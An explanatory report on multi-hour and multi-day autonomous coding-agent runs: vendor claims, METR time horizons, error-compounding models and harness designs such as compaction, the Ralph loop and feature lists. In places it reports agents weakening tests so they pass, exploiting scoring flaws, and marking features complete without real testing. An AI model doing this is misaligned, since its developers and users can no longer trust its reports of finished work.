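# Developer reports of multi-hour and multi-day autonomous coding runs

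## What the reports claim and what a day-long ceiling would mean

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software. A language model reads and edits files, runs programs, reads the output and keeps going until it finishes or something stops it. Since May 2025, AI companies have published accounts of such agents working unattended for seven hours, thirty hours, and later a week or more. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported a week-long effort to build a web browser. A month later, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a two-week effort to build a compiler for the programming language C.

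These accounts bear on the dispute over whether agents can reliably complete work that would take a skilled person longer than about a day. A thirty-hour run is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the time an agent runs is not the time a person would need to do the same work.

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, including instructions, code and test output. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, restarts it, stores its notes and runs its tests. A session is one stretch of agent work from a fresh start to its end. A long run may contain thousands of sessions, and each begins with whatever the harness gives the model. *Work Agents* (2026) therefore treats continuity beyond a single context window as a separate research problem from reasoning within one.

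### Run time, agent-hours and task length

Headlines about long runs mix up three quantities. Run time is how long an agent, or a group of agents, keeps working, measured in clock time. Agent-hours are the combined working time of every agent in the group, so ten agents running side by side for a day produce 240 agent-hours. Task length is how long a skilled person would need to do the same task without AI.

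Suppose a firm's billing program has a rounding error. A skilled programmer would spend an hour reading the code and changing a line, then another hour running the tests, so the task length is two hours. The firm gives the bug to an agent built on a slow model, which spends half an hour writing each fix and an hour testing it. Only the twentieth fix passes, so the run time is 30 hours. If the firm had used five such agents for the same period, it could have advertised 150 agent-hours, but the task length would still be two hours. The firm also asks a faster agent to rewrite the whole program in another language, which would take the programmer 40 hours. The faster agent finishes in four hours, completing a task twenty times as long in less than a seventh of the time the slow agent took.

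Something like the slow agent's run into the next day happens in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the one a run realizes, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty, so a long run can be a symptom of error.

The harness or the prompt can also set how long an agent runs. The harness of *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents optimize AI infrastructure, supports at least 12 hours of continuous work on every task and keeps agents from finishing early. *AgentTime* (2026) added a sentence to the prompt asking agents to work for a given period, from about a minute to several days. OpenAI's Astra kept close to the requested time, but Anthropic's Fable did not. The paper cautions that even a perfect match does not establish that the agent kept working on the task.

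Agent-hours are even easier to inflate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) measured how long OpenAI's staff ran Codex, the company's coding agent. The median employee ran it for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 agent-hours a day, which is possible only by running several agents at once.

Longer runs can still improve results. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, included a randomized comparison on five tasks in which two models had either one run at the full time limit or two runs at half of it. The full-length run scored 3.4 points higher on average than the better of the two half-length runs, picked in hindsight, and the half-length runs did not win on any task. The gain was 13 points on training a model and zero on page layout. However, some agents designing an aircraft worked past their best design and submitted a worse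 one.

### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, built its best-known measure on task length. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. METR has skilled people attempt a set of software tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task length, *t*. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model METR fits a curve to the success probability *p*:

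log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses one half, at *t* = 2^(α/β). The formula does not include the agent's speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly states that the horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a long horizon often goes with a short run time.

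METR also restricts what counts as one task. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each do one. A long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR times people who, like new hires, have little prior knowledge of the project, and a colleague who knew the code might need much less time.

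The evidence is weakest at the task lengths that matter here. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 were eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. It has since added longer tasks, and by late November *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a frontier horizon of about a working week.

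However, a 50% success rate is far from reliable. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones, and they had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon confidently. If that ratio still held, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly seven to ten hours, or about a working day. So two people can disagree about whether the same model has passed the one-day mark because they mean different things by "reliably".

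### Who holds that there is a ceiling

The day-long ceiling is the claim that the length of tasks agents can reliably complete will stop growing, or grow much more slowly, at about one day of human work. Because the claim is about successive models, today's models failing often on long tasks is not enough to support it. Its proponents also need to explain why the limit would be a day rather than an hour or a month.

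It is hard to find anyone who defends a day-long ceiling in print. Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, comes fairly close in spirit. He wrote that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough, and he expected the current approach to stall well short of general AI. But he described a limit on complexity and didn't translate it into hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's and grow more slowly than forecasters expected, but not that they will stop growing at one day.

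Sceptics can sometimes use the findings of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, but the two should not be counted as sceptics themselves. Reanalysing METR's data, they found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take thirty are nearly equally hard for AI, while elsewhere difficulty rises close to linearly with the logarithm of human time. They see no reason in principle for this pattern to continue past about 30 hours, where the tasks run out. The relation could become steeper, which would look like a ceiling on METR's chart, or flatter, which would look like a sudden leap.

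The day-long ceiling is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. It is a more precise version of vague doubts that many people have, and it is useful because evidence could count against it.

### Compounding error

The argument that gives it most support concerns errors that accumulate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute of human work in the task. If the task needs every step to succeed, and the steps fail independently, success falls exponentially with task length, like the survival of a radioactive atom:

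success = 2^(−*T*/*H*)

Here *T* is the task length and *H* is the 50% horizon, both measured by how long the work would take a human. *H* acts as a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it must succeed on both days.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an estimate of *H* = 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At that value, a 40-hour task would succeed about 10% of the time, and a 160-hour task, roughly a month of work, about 0.01% of the time.

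That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR fits a logistic curve in log task length. With its slope set to 1, this becomes success = 1/(1 + *T*/*H*), and the same 12-hour horizon gives 23% and 7%. Ord himself moved away from constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), where he accepted a reanalysis with a Weibull curve. That curve adds a parameter *k* for how risk changes over the task, and a *k* of 1 gives back the half-life model. Estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which means that risk falls as the task goes on. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than he had first supposed, and worse on short ones. The table gives the results of all three models for a 12-hour horizon.

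| Task length | Half-life | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 63% | 58% | 60% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| 160 hours | 0.01% | 4% | 7% |

These figures are illustrations, and no one has measured the bottom row. The curves are almost indistinguishable near the horizon, where METR has most of its evidence, but they differ by a factor of several hundred at 160 hours. The horizon is also uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. With Ord's original formula, the chance of completing a 40-hour task is about 0.5% at the low end of that interval and 66% at the high end.

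*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data behind the Weibull result cannot establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it survives the early part of a task. Suppose every task carries a constant risk of failure per hour, but the risk is higher for some tasks than others. The long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the safer ones, so the pooled curve will flatten as if risk fell within each task. Any logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less could arise this way, or from risk that rises as the work goes on.

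There is some direct evidence that tasks of equal length differ a great deal in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same METR task repeatedly, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if length alone set the odds. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that failures come from random slips accumulating minute by minute. Many of the failures seem to come from tasks that a particular model cannot do, and running it for longer may not help with those.

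Controlled experiments still give compounding some support. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of synthetic tasks and found that geometric decay, the step-by-step version of Ord's curve, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models' accuracy stayed near perfect up to a critical length and then dropped sharply. This critical length is a kind of ceiling, but it varied with the model and the task. In Zhao's own experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps also lowered accuracy on the early steps that the short and long versions shared, so a step can become harder just because it is part of a longer task.

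The half-life model would not imply a ceiling even if it were exactly right. Its formula sets no maximum task length, and a new AI model with half the failure rate has twice the horizon at every level of reliability. A ceiling would also require failure rates to stop falling. *Agent economics: a BOTEC on feasibility*, a forum post built on Ord's model, supplies something like that premise. If agents must retry until they succeed, the cost of a success grows exponentially with task length, while the cost of human labour grows in proportion. With a 12-hour half-life, a 40-hour task takes ten attempts on average and a 160-hour task more than ten thousand. Cheaper computing hardly changes the task length at which agents become more expensive than people. A longer half-life does, but the post ties that to continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning as it works. METR's horizons have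 lengthened a great deal without any such breakthrough, which seems to be evidence against the post's premise as stated.

Ord's formula also leaves out repair. With a 12-hour half-life, an agent fails in about 5.6% of hours of human work. If a verifier (any automatic check of the work) catches nine in ten of those failures and the agent fixes every one it catches, the half-life rises to about 123 hours, and the same model completes the 40-hour task 80% of the time. These assumptions are generous, but the calculation shows why results from a project with a thorough test suite may be a poor guide to results from a project without one.

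### Dividing the work

A long project may be divisible into much shorter tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, observes that several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long project divides fairly well and a project of several person-years nearly always has to be divided. If that holds generally, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. She doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* uses the same idea to suggest that growth in time horizons would speed up, rather than reach a ceiling, once agents can handle week-long tasks from real work.

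*On economics of ASI agents*, another forum post, argues that dividing a task among agents increases the risk. If risk is highest at the start of a task, each fresh agent begins at that higher risk. But this argument assumes that risk falls during a task, and Zhao shows that the horizon data cannot support that assumption.

This dispute covers the browser and compiler projects. Cotra counts both as very well-specified tasks that would take people weeks or months, and thinks agents already have horizons above a hundred hours on such work. Each project could show an agent completing a months-long task or a harness arranging thousands of short ones, and headlines omit the details needed to tell which. A reader can find those details by asking six questions.

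- What did the developer ask for? A request with a published standard behind it leaves far fewer decisions to the agent than a request for a useful product.
- Who divided the work? If people cut the project into pieces, the longest piece is a better guide to the agent's ability than the whole.
- What checked the work, and did the tests exist beforehand or did someone write them for the run?
- What did people change during the run? New instructions, new tests, repairs and restarts are all interventions, and a person who rescues a failing project resets the accumulation of error.
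- How many attempts did the developer discard? At a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts produce at least one success about 65% of the time, and a report of that success alone would look like reliability.
- Can outsiders test the product? Without the code or a working copy, readers have only the developer's description of what the software can do.

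## Single-agent runs of 2025, from seven hours to thirty

The companies' reports from 2025 leave most of those questions unanswered. Between May and November, Anthropic and OpenAI made four claims about long runs, each of which seems to concern a single agent. None of their accounts includes the prompt, the finished code or a log. The table lists what the companies did disclose.

| Model | Claimed run time | Who vouched for it | Task | Check on the result | Human part during the run |
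|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May) | Nearly 7 hours | A customer, Rakuten | A new method in vLLM | Comparison with a reference method | "Occasional guidance" |
| GPT-5-Codex (September) | Over 7 hours | OpenAI | Not named | Unspecified tests | None mentioned |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) | 30 hours or more | Anthropic and an unnamed customer | A chat application, according to the press | None mentioned | "Minimal oversight", according to the press |
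| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) | Over 24 hours | OpenAI | Not named | Unspecified tests | None mentioned |

### Rakuten's seven hours

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted a general manager of AI at Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, who said the model had coded autonomously for nearly seven hours on a complex project. Anthropic had selected and supplied this customer testimonial.

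The fullest account is an Anthropic customer story, *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code*. Kenta Naruse, a machine learning engineer at Rakuten, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to implement a specific method of extracting activation vectors in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Activation vectors are lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text, and engineers can use them to study what the model is computing. Claude Code finished in a single seven-hour run, and its results matched those of a reference method with 99.9% numerical accuracy.

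So a way of producing the right answers already existed. If the agent could compare its numbers with the reference as it worked, it had a verifier that would have exposed many of its mistakes quickly. Anthropic doesn't say whether it could, and doesn't define the 99.9% either. The figure could mean that every number was off by a thousandth, possibly because of rounding, or that one number in a thousand was badly wrong, probably because of a bug.

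Naruse wrote no code during the seven hours but gave "occasional guidance". How much this intervention mattered depends on what the guidance was. Telling the agent to carry on would change little, but telling it after three hours that it had misunderstood how vLLM stores its data could rescue the run. Without a log, nobody outside Rakuten can tell which kind of guidance Naruse gave.

The story's list of key results also overstates what its text reports. The list gives "99.9% accuracy on complex code modifications", which presents one numerical comparison as something like a general success rate. It calls the job refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), although Naruse had asked for a new method. The 12.5 million lines of code that Anthropic attributes to vLLM are the size of the whole library, and the change itself may have touched only a few files.

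Anthropic doesn't say how long the run's task would have taken a person. An engineer who knew vLLM well might have needed a day or two for the extraction method, and a newcomer much longer, but this is a guess. Anthropic does give an estimate for a later project of Naruse's, in which 24 parallel Claude Code sessions update Rakuten's main codebase, a job that would take more than a month by hand. Rakuten's own site carries Anthropic's account in almost the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation.

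### GPT-5-Codex

OpenAI made its first claim in one sentence of a product announcement, *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). The company reported that during testing it had seen GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for coding, work independently for more than seven hours at a time on large, complex tasks. The model revised its code, fixed test failures and eventually delivered a working implementation. OpenAI did not name a task or give the number of attempts, and it ran the test itself, without a customer or outside evaluator.

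The same announcement includes usage data that help explain the long runs. OpenAI ranked its employees' requests by how many tokens (small pieces of text) the model generated. GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5 in the lowest tenth, and spent about twice as long reasoning, editing and testing in the highest tenth. The new model therefore stops sooner on small jobs and keeps going longer on big ones. This is probably useful to customers, but it means that a longer maximum run time partly reflects a change in how persistent the model is, and the seven-hour runs are presumably extreme cases.

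OpenAI almost certainly had better evidence than it published. Codex provides terminal logs and test results with each task, and OpenAI advises developers to review the agent's work before using it in a live product. Readers of the announcement could not review the agent's work from the seven-hour runs.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the chat application

The thirty-hour claim is the best known of the four, and the most confusing to trace. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex, multi-step tasks. The announcement also includes a testimonial from an unnamed customer about "30+ hours of autonomous coding". The announcement doesn't mention a chat application or a line count.

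Field (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* (The Verge), reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had run for 30 hours to code a workplace chat application similar to Slack or Teams. According to Anthropic, it produced about 11,000 lines of code and stopped only when it had completed the task. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Fortune), added the company's description of "minimal oversight". Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) compared the 30 hours with Opus 4's seven. All three outlets published on launch day and repeated Anthropic's account, so their agreement adds little evidence for the claims.

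Interviews with Anthropic's staff leave it unclear which runs the company did and which its customers did. TechCrunch's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, its best AI model for coding* reports that David Hershey, an Anthropic researcher, had seen the model write code for up to 30 hours in early trials with enterprise customers. In that time, it built an application, set up database services, bought domain names and performed a SOC 2 audit. But Sholto Douglas, another Anthropic researcher, said at an event held by The Information that Anthropic had made the Slack-like application itself, in a test. These could be two separate runs, one by a customer and one by the company, or one run that people remembered differently. The reported durations, "up to 30 hours" and "more than 30 hours", also differ slightly.

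There was at least one more chat application. TBPN Digest's *Mike Krieger on building Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), a summary of an interview with Anthropic's product chief, describes a working replica of the company's chat site, claude.ai, with login and messaging. Hershey discussed a replica of the same site on a podcast, and the episode summary, Decoder with Nilay Patel's *The good, the bad, and the future of AI agents* (2025), gives the run time as 12 hours without intervention. TBPN Digest's *Alex Albert on Claude Sonnet 4.5 launch* (2025) describes Anthropic rebuilding its own frontend, the part of a site that users see, in 20 to 30 hours. A claim that Claude built "a chat app" in 12, 20 or 30 hours could refer to any of these.

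Hershey's details also suggest preparation that nobody described, since an agent can't buy a domain name unless someone has given it an account and a way to pay. SOC 2 is a standard under which independent accountants examine a company's security controls. An agent that wrote the software can't provide that independent opinion, so Hershey probably meant that it worked through the checklist, which might well have found real problems.

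The assessment on Decoder with Nilay Patel was more guarded than the launch coverage. According to the podcast, agents were not yet ready for widespread use on complex tasks lasting several days. They did best at coding and often failed at small tasks outside it, such as reading a screen or changing a particular spreadsheet cell.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reported that the new model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. OpenAI had trained the model to use compaction, which replaces older working history with a summary whenever the context window fills up. The announcement thus gives a mechanism for the long runs, which OpenAI's September announcement did not. But it doesn't identify the tasks, as The Decoder, a German technology news site, pointed out at the time.

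OpenAI showed a video of the model refactoring Codex CLI, the open-source command-line version of Codex. The company trimmed the video and sped it up, and did not present it as one of the 24-hour runs. The video shows compaction in use, but viewers can't tell from it how often the agent went wrong.

OpenAI also wrote that the model keeps revising its code and repairing whatever fails the tests, and that it will "ultimately deliver a successful result". This is better read as a description of runs that went well, because the model doesn't always succeed. OpenAI reported that it solved 77.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and 58.1% in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Even when a run ends with every test passing, the program may not work, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test instead of repairing the program. Readers can't rule this out without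 seeing the code.

### What 11,000 lines in 30 hours means

The chat application run is the only one of the four with a reported amount of output. It produced 11,000 lines in 30 hours, or about 370 lines an hour, which is fast for a person but slow for a language model. Assuming ten tokens a line and 50 tokens a second, the model could write out the whole program once in about 37 minutes. The agent may have spent the other 29 hours testing and improving the program, rewriting the same broken feature many times, or waiting for other software to finish, and the average rate would be the same in each case.

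Line counts are no better as a guide to task length. A programmer writing 1,000 lines a day, a plausible pace for routine code that relies on libraries, would need 11 working days to produce 11,000 lines. At 50 lines a day, which is more typical of careful work on a complicated system, it would take 220 days. The final count also excludes code the agent wrote and then deleted.

More lines don't mean harder work, either. One of the refactoring tasks that OpenAI used to test GPT-5-Codex changed 3,541 lines across 232 files of Gitea, a program for hosting code, to pass one variable through the application's functions. That takes care, because a missed function can break the program, but much of the work is making nearly the same edit repeatedly. A chat application can be harder per line because it has to deliver messages to many people at once in the right order, keep them after a restart, and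 hide private channels from non-members. A crude version without these features can still look like Slack in a screenshot.

Some commenters on Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone* (2025) thought that 11,000 lines was twice what a basic chat program needs, while others thought it was far too few for a product with several platforms, account management and group meetings. They could both be right, since nobody knew which features the program had. One commenter searched for details of its quality, found none and concluded that the output must be garbage. The lack of details doesn't prove that, because companies have other reasons to withhold code. Another commenter thought the more important point was that a model could work on one task for 30 hours without breaking down.

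Models that repeat themselves, lose track of the goal or declare the work finished too early don't usually last 30 hours. Going from seven hours to thirty in four months therefore suggests real progress on those failures, which is different from progress in task length.

### METR's horizons at the time

METR's measurements from the same months were much shorter than the run times. The table gives the figures as METR first published them, before later changes to its tasks and statistical method.

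| Model | Claimed run time | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 7 hours | 1 h 20 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | Over 7 hours (GPT-5-Codex) | 2 h 17 min | 26 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 hours or more | 1 h 53 min | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Over 24 hours | 2 h 42 min | 30 min |

METR later estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a very wide confidence interval. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 had a shorter horizon than GPT-5 even though its claimed run time was more than four times as long, so ranking the models by their longest advertised run would have given the wrong order on METR's tasks.

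Comparing human working time with the agent's explains only part of the gap. A Slack-like application with any substance would probably take a programmer at least a week, about twenty times Sonnet 4.5's horizon. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed some tasks that it thought would take an expert more than 20 hours, such as writing a text adventure game to a specification or rebuilding a Flash game by playing it. It expected agents to fail at these more than half the time for the next six months. The chat application looks like the same kind of task, and Anthropic had already reported a success with it.

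But a horizon is based on success rates over many tasks, while a company can announce a single success. Suppose the application was 40 hours of human work. With a horizon of 1 hour 53 minutes, a logistic curve with a slope of 1 gives a success rate of about 4.5%, so a company that tried twenty such projects would have a 60% chance of at least one success. Ord's original half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure, gives each attempt a chance of about one in 2.5 million. If the application really worked, it is therefore strong evidence against constant risk for this kind of task, but hardly any evidence against METR's measurement.

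A collection of launch-day success stories is biased by selection, and METR's data show how large that bias can be. METR constructed an imaginary agent that matched the best result of any real agent on each task. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warned that the figure was far too generous, because picking the best results favors lucky runs and may include runs in which an agent cheated.

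METR also scores its tasks more strictly than the announcements seem to. When an agent clearly exploited a flaw in the scoring, METR manually changed the result to a failure. Counting those runs as successes would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes. When METR instead removed seven broken or unclear tasks, the model's horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by a similar proportion. Both figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are far below 24 hours.

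METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens for each attempt, its largest budget up to then, but found only modest gains beyond 5 million, so longer runs would not have helped much on those tasks. It also tried OpenAI's own Codex harness and a simple harness with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual harness, and with the Codex harness the estimated time horizon fell below an hour. In these tests, the features that let a model run for a day did not let it complete longer tasks, though METR could not run the alternatives on exactly the same tasks and suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different style of work.

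OpenAI cooperated with METR on this evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement that gave the company's communications and legal staff approval over the published report, which is a reason for some caution about what the report leaves out. But the report did include a time horizon of under three hours, an unflattering result next to a claim of 24 hours.

The horizons may also overstate or understate what agents can do on real projects, so they don't show that the reported run times are hype. METR found that agents usually did worse in messy real settings than on its benchmark. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. But a well-specified project with a good verifier may be easier than METR's average task of the same length, and the Rakuten run may have been such a project.

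The 2025 horizons were well short of a working day, so they could not show whether progress would stop there. METR used them to extrapolate OpenAI's progress under deliberately aggressive assumptions, which gave an upper estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Its corrected estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. This isn't a clean test of the forecast, because the company and the task set had changed, but a measured 50% horizon had passed the length of a working day within three months of the 24-hour announcement.

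## How harnesses keep an agent working past its memory limit

A run of 24 or 30 hours produces far more text than a context window can hold, so something outside the model has to keep the work going. The launch announcements contain few details about how this is done. Between July 2025 and spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers and an independent programmer, Geoffrey Huntley, published much more detailed descriptions of their harnesses.

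### What goes wrong without one

A coding agent stops when its model replies with a message instead of calling another tool. The message may be a question for the user or a claim that the work is finished, but either one ends an unattended run.

An agent's work also degrades before its context window is full. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the finding that models recall information less accurately as the window fills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began wrapping up its work early as it approached what it took to be its limit, which Anthropic named "context anxiety." The thirty-hour claim was about this model, so that run may well have relied on a harness that kept restarting it.

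In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described what happened when Claude Opus 4.5 ran in a simple loop with a one-line request to build a clone of claude.ai. The agent tried to write the whole application at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, it found half-written code with no explanation, guessed at what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application working again. Later in the project, it would start a new session, see that many features existed and declare the job done.

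### Compaction

That loop already had compaction, meaning the model replaced its older history with a summary each time the window filled. But the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what later work will need. Suppose an agent spends an hour finding out that a library's date function ignores time zones, and the summary records only that it fixed a calendar bug. Six hours later, it may make the same mistake when it uses that function to send reminders.

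The losses can add up over a long run. With a window of 200,000 tokens and summaries of 20,000, a run of five million tokens needs 27 compactions. If each one preserves a given detail 95% of the time, a detail from the start has about a 25% chance of lasting to the end. Real summaries probably keep the important facts more reliably, but nobody has published the rate.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes the company's hosted service, which stores a complete log of the session outside the context window and lets the agent reread any part of it. The agent can therefore recover information that has dropped out of its context, provided it realises that something is missing.

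The alternative to compaction is a reset, in which the harness starts a new agent with an empty context window and a handover file. Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because compaction alone did not stop it from finishing early. Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, and Anthropic found that the resets had become "dead weight". The conference talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) dated the change one model later, to Opus 4.6, but both of Anthropic's written accounts date it to Opus 4.5.

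### The Ralph loop

Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, built a method around resets. In its simplest form, one line of shell script starts a coding agent with the text of a prompt file, waits for it to exit, and starts another with the same text. The script keeps no record of the project, so each session passes information to the next only through the project's files.

In each session, the agent reads the specifications and a to-do list, picks the most important item and searches the code to check whether it already exists. Huntley added the search because agents often missed existing code and wrote it a second time. The agent then writes the missing piece, runs the tests for it, updates the to-do list and saves a snapshot of the code (a commit) in the version-control program git. Huntley also has the agent write down why each test matters, because in later sessions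 it won't have the reasoning and might otherwise delete the test.

He insisted on one item per session because he found that results got worse as the context window filled up. To save space, the main agent hands searching and file-writing to subagents, which have their own context windows. His prompt allows up to 500 subagents at once but only one for building and testing.

Huntley used the loop to create CURSED, a new programming language with its own compiler. The loop ran overnight while he slept, but the project still needed a lot of his attention. He worked out the specifications in long conversations with the agent, watched its output for bad patterns and changed the prompt when he saw them. He threw out the to-do list several times. Some mornings the code didn't compile, and he had to choose between restoring an earlier version and writing new prompts to rescue the current one. Once,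 the compiler errors were too long for Claude's context window, so he gave them to Google's Gemini and had it write a repair plan.

The specification for the lexer, the part of a compiler that splits source code into words and symbols, defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways. The mistake lasted a month, and the loop wasted a lot of time on it before Huntley noticed. He concluded that the method needs senior engineers, will get a new project about 90% done, and is unsuitable for existing codebases.

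In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) describes trying the loop on an existing codebase. After spending an hour writing coding standards, half of it with an experienced engineer, Dex left the loop to reorganise the code that controlled a product's interface. Within six hours, the loop reported that the work was finished. The team mostly liked the result but never merged it, because it soon conflicted with other changes to the code. In another experiment, one loop wrote the specifications for a productivity application and a second loop built it, while Dex read neither the specifications nor the code. Dex wrote that "the output sucked" and that the specifications turned out to be "way off base".

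Anthropic later released a plugin with the same name, *Ralph Loop*. When Claude tries to stop, the plugin blocks the exit and gives it the prompt again, until Claude produces an agreed phrase such as "DONE" or reaches a maximum number of rounds. This helps when an agent stops too soon, though Claude still decides when to produce the phrase. Prabaker and Wilson point out that the plugin runs in a single session with compaction, whereas Huntley's script starts a new session each time. Dex thought the plugin missed the point of the method, which was to give small pieces of work their own context windows rather than to run forever.

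### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's November 2025 harness also starts fresh sessions, and adds a feature list that makes it harder for an agent to declare the work finished too early. The first session, which Anthropic calls the initializer agent, has a special prompt. It writes the feature list, a progress file and a script that starts the application, then makes a first commit. For the claude.ai clone, it listed more than 200 features, each with a description, steps for checking it and a flag marking it as failing. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's post, the initializer and the later coding agents are the same system with different opening prompts.

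Every later session follows the same routine:

1. Read the progress file and the recent git history.
2. Start the application and check that something basic works. In the clone, this meant opening a chat, sending a message and getting a reply.
3. Choose one feature that the list still marks as failing.
4. Build it, then try it in a browser as a user would.
5. If it works, mark it as passing, commit the code and update the progress file.

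The list is only useful if the agents leave it alone. Anthropic stored it as JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than an ordinary text document. Anthropic also told the agents in the prompt that removing or editing tests was unacceptable.

But the agent that builds a feature also decides whether to mark it as passing. Claude tended to mark features complete after testing only the code behind them, even when they didn't work for a user. Telling it to test in a browser helped a great deal. It still couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through Puppeteer, the tool it used to control the browser, and features that relied on them stayed buggier.

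ZenML notes that Anthropic gave no completion rates, bug counts or costs for this harness. Anthropic's post is therefore much better evidence of how a long run works than of how often one succeeds. The company had tried the harness on web applications and, according to VentureBeat, said it did not yet know whether one general agent or several specialised ones would work better.

Anthropic's accounts also differ on how much the user had to specify before a run. In the 2025 post, the initializer expands a short request into the feature list, but in 2026 Anthropic wrote that this harness had required a detailed specification from the user. Both may be true of different runs, so a reader who knows only that an agent "built a clone of claude.ai" can't tell how detailed the user's instructions were.

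### One feature across three sessions

Suppose someone asks this harness for a workplace chat application. A user should be able to send a message in a channel and still see it after reloading the page.

In the first session, the initializer adds this feature to the list with four steps: open a channel, send a message, check that it appears, then reload the page and check that the message is still there. It marks the feature as failing and writes no code for it.

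Forty sessions later, a coding agent picks the messaging feature. It builds the message box and sends a test message, which appears but vanishes on reload because the code kept it only in the page's temporary memory. The agent tries saving the message in the browser's permanent storage, then realises that other users would never see it. Its context window is nearly full, so it undoes that attempt, commits the part that works and leaves the feature marked as failing. In the progress file, it writes that messages vanish on reload, that they need to go in the database, and that browser storage won't work.

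In the next session, the agent has none of this in its context until it reads the file. It then adds a database table, goes through all four steps, marks the feature as passing and commits the code.

| Place | What it holds in this example | What is left when a session ends |
|---|---|---|
| Model | General knowledge of browsers and databases, and the current session's reasoning | The general knowledge |
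| Files | The code, the feature list, and the note about browser storage | Whatever the session wrote down |
| Tests | The requirement that a message appears and survives a reload | The requirement, if later sessions leave it intact |

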